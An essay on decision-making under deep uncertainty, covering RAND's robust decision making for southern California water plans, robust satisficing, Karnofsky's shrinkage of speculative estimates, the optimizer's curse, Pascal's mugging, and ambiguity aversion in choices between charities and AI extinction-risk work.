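Most of the climate economists gave each model a weight before working out a policy. Water planners often can't do this because they face deep uncertainty, which means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on the models, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts list some policies, simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policies and compare the ones that remain.

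### Testing a plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency manages water in part of southern California. In 2005 slightly more than half its supply came from a local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but had not considered how climate change might affect it. In *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) expected information about such effects to remain deeply uncertain for the foreseeable future.

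RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that winter precipitation might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The researchers combined possible weather sequences with different assumptions about groundwater, urban development, prices and delays to the recycling programme. For 200 futures in which precipitation declined, they used a computer model to calculate the cost of supplying water until 2040, plus the cost of any shortages. They counted the plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, which was within 20% of what the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held.

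The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. A statistical search showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together: precipitation fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less water soaked into the groundwater basin.

The researchers then tested eight revised plans. Four had the agency add measures immediately and make no later changes. The other four allowed it to add measures later if its reserve (available supply minus demand), averaged over five years, fell below a set level. Allowing the original plan to change in this way cut failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every measure at once eliminated almost all the failures.

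RAND did not choose a plan for the agency. The agency expected many local sources to cost less than imports, so early action looked cheap, but taking every measure at once might have used up too much staff time and political goodwill. According to MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing on adaptation to climate change, Lempert and David Groves recommended a compromise in 2010. The agency would immediately expand a groundwater storage programme and speed up recycling, then invest more in efficiency and stormwater capture if shortages seemed likely. This plan eliminated more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes. The recommendation therefore depended only partly on the number of failures.

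Failure in 120 of 200 futures also does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The researchers had left out every future in which precipitation increased. Adding 200 wet futures in which the plan stayed within the limit would have halved the failure rate without anyone learning anything about the climate. However, Uncertain Futures, a website that summarises the fuller study, reports that with more rain and effective recycling, the plan would produce more water than the region needed, at unnecessary cost.

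### Robust satisficing and the safeguard

The decision rule most closely associated with this method is robust satisficing, which prefers the policy that meets a chosen threshold across the widest range of futures. Lempert has sometimes described robust decision making as only a way to frame decisions, but Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, treat robust satisficing as a rule for making them. Planners can apply it to individual futures or to a set C of probabilities. In the second case, the value of an option f is

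V(f) = μ({P in C : E_P[u(f)] ≥ t}),

where t is the threshold and μ measures how much of the set meets it.

In the safeguard example, the expected loss in the low-risk and high-risk worlds is 1 and 100 units without the safeguard, and 10.5 and 60 with it. The rule gives these verdicts for different limits on that loss:

| Limit on expected loss | Buying passes in | Not buying passes in | Verdict |
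|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Neither world | Low-risk world | Don't buy |
| 30 | Low-risk world | Low-risk world | Tie |
| 70 | Both worlds | Low-risk world | Buy |
| 120 | Both worlds | Both worlds | Tie |

The choice therefore depends on the threshold. The strictest limit in the table favours doing nothing. Neither option can keep the expected loss below 5 in the high-risk world, so only the other world affects the comparison, and there the safeguard's cost counts against it. Setting a very demanding safety standard could thus lead someone to choose no protection.

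The tie at 30 disappears if the set contains every probability from 0.1% to 10%, because buying then meets the limit up to a probability of 4%, and not buying only up to 3%. For limits between 1 and 100, the highest acceptable price is half the limit, so a decision-maker with a limit of 70 would pay up to 35 units. That price would stay the same if the range were extended to 20%, although the same extension doubled the maxmin price. But it would also stay the same if new evidence made 10% look very unlikely without ruling it out.

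### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

Mogensen and Thorstad see the appeal of robustness, because a policy that is best according to someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Maxmin expected utility guards against this, but it judges each policy only by the probabilities least favorable to it. Robust satisficing considers how each policy performs across all the probabilities that the evidence allows.

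Their first challenge is that measuring how much of the set a policy satisfies seems to require a probability for each part of the set. Lempert has linked the rule to an older one, Martin Starr's domain criterion, which explicitly gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities. Savage pointed out that anyone with such weights can use them to average the assignments into a single one, and so could have used expected utility from the start.

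Mogensen and Thorstad reply that μ need not be a probability. Some philosophers think that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person should have an imprecise belief. On this view, no member of the set is the correct probability, so μ does not measure the chance that the correct one lies in some part of the set. But they are unsure how convincing this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when planners count futures, as RAND usually does, because exactly one future will happen.

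This objection matters less for the safeguard. The better option meets the limit at every probability where the worse one does, so changing the weights cannot reverse their ranking. The weights matter when each policy succeeds in some futures where the other fails. A water agency that builds a lot of capacity may do well in dry futures and overspend in wet ones, while a cheaper plan may do well in wet futures and badly in dry ones. Which plan passes more often then depends on how many dry and wet futures the analysts include.

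A larger study shows how much these choices can affect the count. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a test of a regional water plan in 4,848 futures. These combined 101 climates, four projections of housing and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, and two about pumping rules in northern California, each with and without a proposed water project called WaterFix. The plan failed in a future if the chance of a shortage above 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 million cubic metres) exceeded 10% in any year before 2035.

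With WaterFix in place, the plan failed in 565 of 2,424 futures, or 23%. About 350 of these failures came from the high-growth projection, which accounted for a quarter of the futures even though the researchers considered two of the other projections more likely. Without that projection, the failure rate would have been about 12%. WaterFix's backers later withdrew its permit application, so starting from futures that included it was itself optimistic. The researchers used their results to decide which trends the district should monitor, not to rank competing plans, so how the futures were weighted mattered much less.

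### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is that, even if counting is justified, planners need a reason to count acceptable results instead of the best ones. Planners who use Starr's criterion choose the policy that is best under the largest share of the probabilities in the set. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to plurality voting, with each probability counting as one vote for the policy that is best under it. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where each voter can support every acceptable candidate.

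Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a technology subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone then divides it into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would probably approve of the other too, so the split would probably not change the result. This is an advantage in policy analysis, where an analyst can divide almost any policy into dozens of versions.

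The advantage depends on having a fixed threshold. RAND's researchers often define an acceptable result as one with low regret, so adding an option can change which of the others are acceptable. With a regret limit of 42 in the safeguard example, buying and not buying are both acceptable in both worlds. If the risky venture that misled the regret minimiser becomes available, buying is no longer acceptable in the low-risk world, and not buying becomes the preferred choice.

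Lempert and colleagues defend regret because policymakers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that irrelevant options don't affect the choice. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms, so a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. This is a good argument for a fixed threshold when survival is at stake, but it doesn't establish where to put the threshold for a policy that only lowers a risk.

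They admit that showing approval voting to be better than plurality voting does not make it the best method. Averaging the expected utilities across the set would also prevent vote-splitting, and it would account for how far each policy misses the threshold. In the Inland Empire study, a future costing $5.3 billion counted as one failure, the same as a future costing just over $3.75 billion. Anyone willing to supply the weights for robust satisficing already has what they need to calculate the average. The case for the threshold is therefore strongest when planners know what result they must avoid but cannot say how much worse one failure is than another.

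There is also little direct evidence that the method improves long-term decisions. Existing studies examine how people use and perceive its tools, because the long-term results are not yet known.

### Policies that help whatever AI turns out to be

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar notion of robustness to AI. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, while others expect a superintelligence that people may be unable to control. They doubt that evidence will settle this disagreement, and they reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe as ungrounded. Compromise is also difficult, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence,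 but it would concentrate power and leave many products exposed to the same flaw.

They advise policymakers to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They divide resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret" because they would help however AI develops. Examples of these include protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government, building early-warning systems and protecting whistleblowers.

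These policies are attractive because people can support them without agreeing about the future. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may still be right, because it is even more important not to slow down work on defences if AI is abnormal.

But a policy can help in every future and still do too little in the worst one. In the safeguard example, a measure that halves the risk saves at least as much as it costs in both worlds only if it costs 0.5 units or less. Suppose a planner finds a measure that removes a tenth of the risk for 0.1 units. It passes this no-regret test, but leaves an expected loss of 90.1 units in the high-risk world. The 10-unit safeguard fails the test but keeps that loss below 70. Policymakers who choose only no-regret policies in effect reject any measure that costs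 more than it would save in the low-risk world. They should also check whether their policies together do enough if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of policies includes promoting competition and releasing models that anyone can download. They acknowledge that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, but would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. By their own standard, these policies are not robust. Changing course would also be difficult, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The Inland Empire's agency could wait because it would see its reserves falling while it could still use its other measures.

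The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay access to these abilities only briefly, and a cheaper way to train models could make them ineffective. They would rather improve security at hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic biology products that attackers could use to make weapons.

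This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone. But it concerns people who misuse AI, and better screening or security may not be enough if developers lose control of a very capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, so a few extra months may be worth having. They concede that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience, which is another reason to ask how their proposals would perform if the government carried out only some of them.

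### Few applications to AI so far

Few studies appear to apply robust decision making fully to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators facing deep uncertainty be able to act early, adapt quickly and use risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to the method. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, whatever course the technology takes, and keep its long-term options open. These works share the aims of robust decision making, but they do not test particular policies in thousands of futures.

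RAND has also run crisis exercises about advanced AI. Girven reports 52 sessions in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders spent two hours responding to a scenario. The sessions are meant to help people prepare, not to predict what will happen. They can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they can't show how often a policy would fail across a wide range of conditions.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, recommends using existing software to generate thousands of scenarios. Building a model that predicts what each policy would do in each scenario is harder. The Inland Empire researchers had a model of water flows that they could check against weather records from 1980 to 2003. People can use robust decision making even if they disagree about how likely the inputs are, but they still need a credible model of how those inputs lead to results.

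One part of the method, mapping which policy does better at different probabilities, would be useful even with a very simple model. In a study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert made such a map to compare carbon taxes with a mixture of taxes and subsidies, varying the probabilities of severe climate damage and of departures from standard economic assumptions. For the safeguard, the same kind of map has a single boundary, at a 2% probability of catastrophe. Two people who put the risk at 4% and 40% are both above that boundary, so they would not need to settle their disagreement before buying the safeguard.

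## A charity's long shot: shrinking speculative estimates

A donor comparing charities may find one estimate based on field trials and another, a thousand times higher, reached by multiplying guesses. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that the higher figure should barely change the donor's mind. The essay was partly a reply to people who think preventing human extinction must be the best cause because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else. It is probably the best argument for discounting an expected harm without giving up expected utility, since Karnofsky corrects the estimate and keeps the decision rule.

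He gives the example of two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding, in effect, ten reviews of 3.66 stars, the average, to each beer's real ones. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Even an unbiased estimate, one whose errors would average out over many repetitions, may need this correction. Toby Ord, co-author of the paper on flawed collider arguments, gives an example in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. Someone who scores 150 on an IQ test will probably score lower on a second one, because the population average is 100 and a score that high is more often lucky than unlucky.

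### How far to shrink

Let v be the true value of an action and x an estimate of it. Before seeing the estimate, the donor believes that v has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation s, the prior spread. The estimate's error is also normal, with standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the density of v after the donor sees x is proportional to

exp(−v²/2s²) · exp(−(x − v)²/2e²).

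This is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where v/s² = (x − v)/e². Solving for v gives

adjusted value = x · s² / (s² + e²).

An estimate whose error equals the prior spread keeps half its value, and one whose error is three times the prior spread keeps a tenth. Suppose the prior spread is 10. An action with an estimated value of 1,000 and an error of 1,000 has an adjusted value of about 0.1, while an action with an estimated value of 10 and an error of 10 has an adjusted value of 5. After adjustment, the second action is worth about fifty times as much as the first, even though its original estimate was a hundred times smaller.

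The safeguard's estimated benefit was 25.25 units, and its price was 10. If such safeguards were worth nothing on average, the adjusted benefit would fall below the price once the estimate's error exceeded about 1.23 times the prior spread. This result depends on the assumed average, because shrinkage moves an estimate towards the prior mean but never past it. Someone who expected a typical safeguard of this kind to be worth 12 units would buy it however large the error, since its adjusted benefit would stay above 12.

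Karnofsky admits he can't say what the right prior for charities is, and he would rather state an intuition openly than calculate with a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. David Barry, a commenter, shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose a programme that saves a life for $100 is among the best 5%. If the middle 95% of programmes differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, the typical one costs about $4,500 per life. If they differ by a factor of ten, it costs about $260. Karnofsky's own prior was sceptical because his staff kept finding that the estimates they checked were too optimistic. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports serious faults in a leading source of figures on how much good aid programmes do for their cost.

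### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several estimates creates a further bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

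The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because luck then has less influence on which option ranks first. The figures below come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced much lower figures in the original paper.

| Gap between true values, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
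|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

A longer list makes the bias worse. With ten equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, and with a thousand by about 3.2.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer overestimates what its decisions will achieve but doesn't make bad decisions. This holds when all the estimates are equally reliable. When they aren't, the choice can also be wrong, as a commenter points out in *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* by contrasting AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people. Suppose the transfers have an estimated value of 8 with an error of 2, and the research has an estimated value of 40 with an error of 30. If the prior spread is 10 for both, the adjusted values are 7.7 for the transfers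 and 4 for the research, so the transfers now rank higher.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same Bayesian adjustment as Karnofsky, and call it "disciplined skepticism". A donor who picks AI from a long list because it had the most alarming estimate has good reason to apply it. But selection can also make a risk look smaller than it is. A company that assesses twenty designs and releases the one with the lowest estimated risk should expect the true risk to be higher than the estimate, just as the lowest bidder for a building contract has often underestimated the cost.

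### When the prior has a fat tail

Ord accepted the need for an adjustment but objected to the normal prior. Some health programmes save nearly as much money as they cost, or more, so their benefit per dollar has no upper limit. A normal prior practically rules out such cases and can lead to absurd results. Suppose the estimate of 1,000 had an error of only 20. With a prior spread of 10, the formula shrinks it to 200, which would mean the estimate was off by 40 times its usual error.

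A Cauchy distribution also has a single central peak, but its tails follow a power law. If half its probability lies within 10 of zero, the estimate with an error of 20 shrinks only to about 999. The very rough estimate, with an error of 1,000, shrinks to about 9.5, which is still a severe reduction but almost a hundred times the result under the normal prior.

How fast the tail falls also determines how the adjusted value changes as the estimate grows. Suppose the error always equals the estimate, and the prior probability of a value beyond v falls as v^(−a). If a is greater than 2, the adjusted value eventually falls in inverse proportion to the estimate, as it does with a normal prior. If a is between 1 and 2, it falls more slowly. At 1 it levels off, and below 1 it grows without limit, so a large enough estimate would justify any sacrifice, however rough the estimate was. The boundary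 at 1 is the same one at which Anthoff and Tol's carbon costs had an infinite average.

Karnofsky replied that a normal or log-normal prior was a more reasonable approximation for extinction risks than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it. With a log-normal prior, the formula shrinks the estimate's order of magnitude. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and somebody estimates that a charity is 1,000 times as good as the typical one, with a standard error of three orders of magnitude. The adjusted median is only twice the typical charity's value. But a decision based on expected value needs the mean, which the estimate raises from about 14 to about 22 times the typical charity's value.

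### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula is for raw estimates that have not yet been combined with a prior. Ord made this point in his comments, and it limits how the argument applies to a probability of AI catastrophe. In *Error-adjusted expected value* (2011), Chappell used Karnofsky's analysis to support his suspicion of rough estimates that some frightening technology will destroy the world. He thought such a figure should count for less than an equal, well-established probability of an asteroid strike. This is reasonable if the figure comes from a model or a string of guesses. If it is someone's final judgement, it may already include the adjustment, as with the correction for flawed arguments.

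In the safeguard example, the benefit is either 0.5 or 50 units, with equal credence, so the average is 25.25. The credences already describe what the decision-maker believes after weighing the evidence, including any reasons to distrust the high figure, so the average needs no further discount. Someone could easily adjust it again by treating the standard deviation of 24.75 as the estimate's error. With a prior spread of 15, this would reduce the benefit to 6.8 units and might lead them to refuse to buy the safeguard.

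Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing extinction risks, takes this view in the comments on his essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022). He thinks people who find AI risk outlandish may reasonably cut the estimates by orders of magnitude, but should then take their adjusted figure at face value. Karnofsky finds this unsatisfactory, arguing in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even after adjusting the probability. That may be sensible, but it does not follow from his formula and, like a donor's ambiguity aversion, requires a different decision rule.

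The objection doesn't prove that any particular person has adjusted enough. Someone whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 10% after reading one essay may still be taking that essay too literally.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called an extreme case of the problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and promises to bring him a vast reward the next day. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. If the promised reward is worth more than 10 quadrillion livres to him, maximising expected value means handing over the wallet.

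Even if Pascal is 99.99% sure that the whole argument is wrong, the mugger can offset that doubt by multiplying the reward by 10,000. Karnofsky answers that a bigger promise should also be less believable. If the prior spread is 1 and a claim of X has an error of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. This matches the intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more attention than a threat to harm trillions. But the adjustment works only if the prior's tail is thin enough, and experience provides very little evidence about a tail that far out.

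A commenter on Lewis's essay suggests asking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. The mugger's argument fails this test because, for all Pascal knows, another stranger will reward him even more for refusing. But the test should not count against a safeguard when there is evidence that the safeguard reduces the danger.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, and leaves the threshold to personal judgement, within reason. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, which condenses a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions two eighteenth-century thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768.

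Any threshold makes the answer depend on how people divide up a risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century is far above Buffon's threshold, but spread evenly it comes to about three in a million per day, which is far below the threshold. Lewis makes a similar point about crossing the road without looking. He roughly estimates that doing so once has an 8 in a million chance of causing serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being seriously hurt.

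Another difficulty is that every possible outcome may be below the threshold, for example if someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at both ends of the distribution except to break ties. Kosonen argues that even this rule would not ignore extinction, because there is a reasonable chance of something worse. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the idea either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate or leads to circular preferences.

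Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble is more general. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10^50,000 years and the chance of getting it is less than 1 in 10^21.

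If every swap is an improvement, and improvements add up, the last ticket must be better than the first. Any theory therefore has to accept one of three things:

- **Recklessness:** an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain good.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

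Maximizing expected utility is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. A limit on how bad things can get, like the one Millner suggested for climate catastrophe, is the same timidity applied to harms.

Timidity causes problems even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose a mechanism saves 1,000 people with probability 0.1. A new version saves 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where the original would have worked, it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000 and, in the same 1% of cases, 998. Each version seems clearly better than the one before. The thousandth new version saves 10^1,003 people with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody, yet under a timid theory it may be no better than the original. Bounded value can also mean that helping the world's poorest people hardly matters if enough good things have already happened in distant galaxies.

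Recklessness seems no easier to accept. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a gamble in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The gamble creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, four if it comes on the second, and so on, doubling with each further flip. The expected number of lives is infinite, although the actual number will always be finite. Someone who values lives in proportion to their number would have to choose this gamble over any guaranteed finite number of lives.

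Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count even more heavily against timidity about harms, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it. We don't need to resolve this to make the safeguard decision, because it concerns a 5% risk of a fixed loss. Bostrom's calculation comes much closer to recklessness, because it relies on a tiny reduction in risk and an enormous future population.

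### A large danger and a small difference

People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% or 10% are not making a Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working on AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%. Its own estimate is perhaps 1%, about the proportion of people with red hair. Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher. Airlines train pilots for engine failures even though these cause fatal crashes on fewer than one in a million flights.

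Even if catastrophe is likely, a particular action may have little chance of preventing it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to rig the flip for heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger is almost certainly lying.

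One person's effect on extinction risk may be very small. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, and $10,000 by 1 in 10 billion. For the first estimate, she assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century and that the money removes 1% of that risk. If the risk were 10%, a $10,000 donation would still lower the probability by only about 1 in 100 million.

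If each donor ignored this difference because it fell below a threshold, together they would miss the larger reduction they could achieve as a group. Kosonen compares this to an asteroid that many cheap defences would almost certainly stop, though each is unlikely to make the difference. She concludes that donors should consider what the whole group can achieve. A commenter on the summary objects that no donor controls the group, so someone who cares only about outcomes should compare the options they have as an individual. Expected utility avoids the problem because each small reduction counts in proportion to its size. If 1,000 mathematicians contributed equally to the 0.1% reduction that Gowers imagines, each would lower the risk by one in a million and save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

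Unlike a donor, a government that could buy the safeguard would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points, and no proposed threshold would exclude a change that large. Thornley thinks individuals also have a good enough chance of making a difference, because most people are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. Those connections show that influence is possible, but they are little help in estimating how likely it is.

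Some tiny probabilities are also much better supported than others. Chappell, commenting on Lewis's essay, says that one vote among millions is worth casting because the chance of deciding the election falls roughly in proportion to the number of people the result affects, and good models support that estimate. He would reserve "Pascalian" for tiny probabilities that people have more or less made up. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect ignorance, and finds a better case for rounding down the second kind.

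Any estimate of the chance that a year of one person's research will prevent an AI catastrophe is hard to support with evidence. Another commenter on Lewis's essay describes making such an estimate from five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If those errors are independent and the prior spread is also a factor of ten, the log-normal formula gives the estimate a sixth of the weight. A project estimated to be 1,000 times as valuable as a typical one would then be expected to be about three times as valuable. Karnofsky's discount may therefore apply more strongly to claims about what a particular project will achieve than to the probability of catastrophe.

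## Bed nets or extinction risk: when dislike of ambiguity counts against mitigation

Suppose a donor must choose between malaria nets and work on preventing human extinction. Field trials show roughly what nets achieve, but nobody has measured how much any project lowers the risk of extinction. Even after shrinking the estimate for extinction work, as Karnofsky recommends, the donor may find that it has the higher expected value. Some donors in this position still give to nets because they dislike acting on unknown probabilities.

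Whether ambiguity aversion supports that choice depends on whether the donor applies it to how the world goes or to the difference the donor makes. The safeguard example separates the two:

| | Probability 0.1% | Probability 10% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without the safeguard | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| World with the safeguard | −10.5 | −60 | −60 |
| Difference from buying it | −9.5 | +40 | −9.5 |

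A maxmin decision-maker who looks at the world buys the safeguard, as before. One who looks at the difference compares −9.5 with the zero from doing nothing, and refuses. Milder forms of ambiguity aversion also pull in opposite directions, as the highest acceptable prices show:

| Rule | Applied to the world | Applied to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal credences | 25.25 | 25.25 |
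| Smooth ambiguity, parameter 0.02 | About 41 | About 19 |
| Weight α on the worst case | 0.5 + 49.5α | 50 − 49.5α |
| Maxmin expected utility | 50 | 0.5 |

Expected utility gives the same price either way because the average of a difference is the difference between the averages. The other rules don't have this property.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) compares three kinds of programme. A steady programme, such as distributing bed nets, reliably makes things a little better. Existential insurance makes a rare disaster less likely, and an existential lottery ticket makes a rare triumph, such as colonising other galaxies, more likely. In her example, a disaster is worth −100, an ordinary future 0 and a triumph 100. Insurance lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the lottery ticket raises the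 chance of triumph by one percentage point, and the steady programme slightly improves the ordinary future. Each adds 1 unit of expected value.

Buchak's theory of risk, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best,

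V = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃)) · (u₃ − u₂).

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is expected utility. A cautious person's r shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, for example by squaring them. Suppose the disaster and the triumph each start with a 5% chance. With squared probabilities, the insurance is worth 1.91 units, the steady programme 1 and the lottery ticket 0.11. Risk aversion therefore favours preventing disasters over distributing nets when their expected values are equal.

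Ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect in her example. Suppose the insurance might lower the chance of disaster by anything from zero to two points. Its expected gain is then between 0 and 2 units. Someone who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case values it at 0.5, less than the steady programme, which is still worth 1. The lottery ticket's value falls by the same amount if its effect is equally ambiguous. Without ambiguity aversion, the steady programme never ranks above both others, since cautious people prefer the insurance and risk-seekers prefer the lottery ticket.

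The result in Buchak's example comes from assuming that the baseline risk is known and the effect of the donation is not, as with the safeguard that might remove all of the risk or none. It doesn't come from considering only the difference the donor makes, because her donor cares about the whole world. For extinction risk, the baseline and the effect of the donation are both unknown, so her example doesn't settle whether dislike of ambiguity counts against mitigation.

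Insurance is also the cautious choice only if the disaster is the worst thing that could happen. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives extinction a value close to zero and adds a worse possibility, a billion years of misery. This has a probability of 1 in 10 million, while an equally long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, which raises expected value. But if r raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one 15 in 100 million, so hastening extinction ranks above preventing it. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject one of the premises, and takes no side. The ranking reverses if the miserable future has a probability of one in a billion, and we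 have little evidence for choosing between these figures.

Both kinds of aversion can justify splitting a donation. In another of Buchak's examples, each $100 does 2 units of good if a charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose one of two charities, A and B, has a 75% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance, but the donor doesn't know which is which. Giving $200 to A has an expected gain of either 2.5 or 3.5 units, while giving $100 to each has an expected gain of 3. But if other donors already give much more to A than to B, a donor who wants to hedge the total should give all $200 to B. Splitting a small gift then makes sense mainly for someone who cares about what their own money does.

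### Making a difference and making things better

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this concern with one's own effect fits badly with benevolence. A purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. Such a person might still dislike ambiguity. But the size of the extinction risk humanity faces is already very unclear, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that work to reduce it makes the future more ambiguous.

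They define the difference someone makes as how much better things turn out than if that person had done nothing. In one example, Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe so he can save more people. This is an odd hope for a benevolent person, but it does no harm, because Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is and will help either way.

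Uncertainty can turn the same attitude into a worse choice. Suppose a coin toss will determine how good the world is:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

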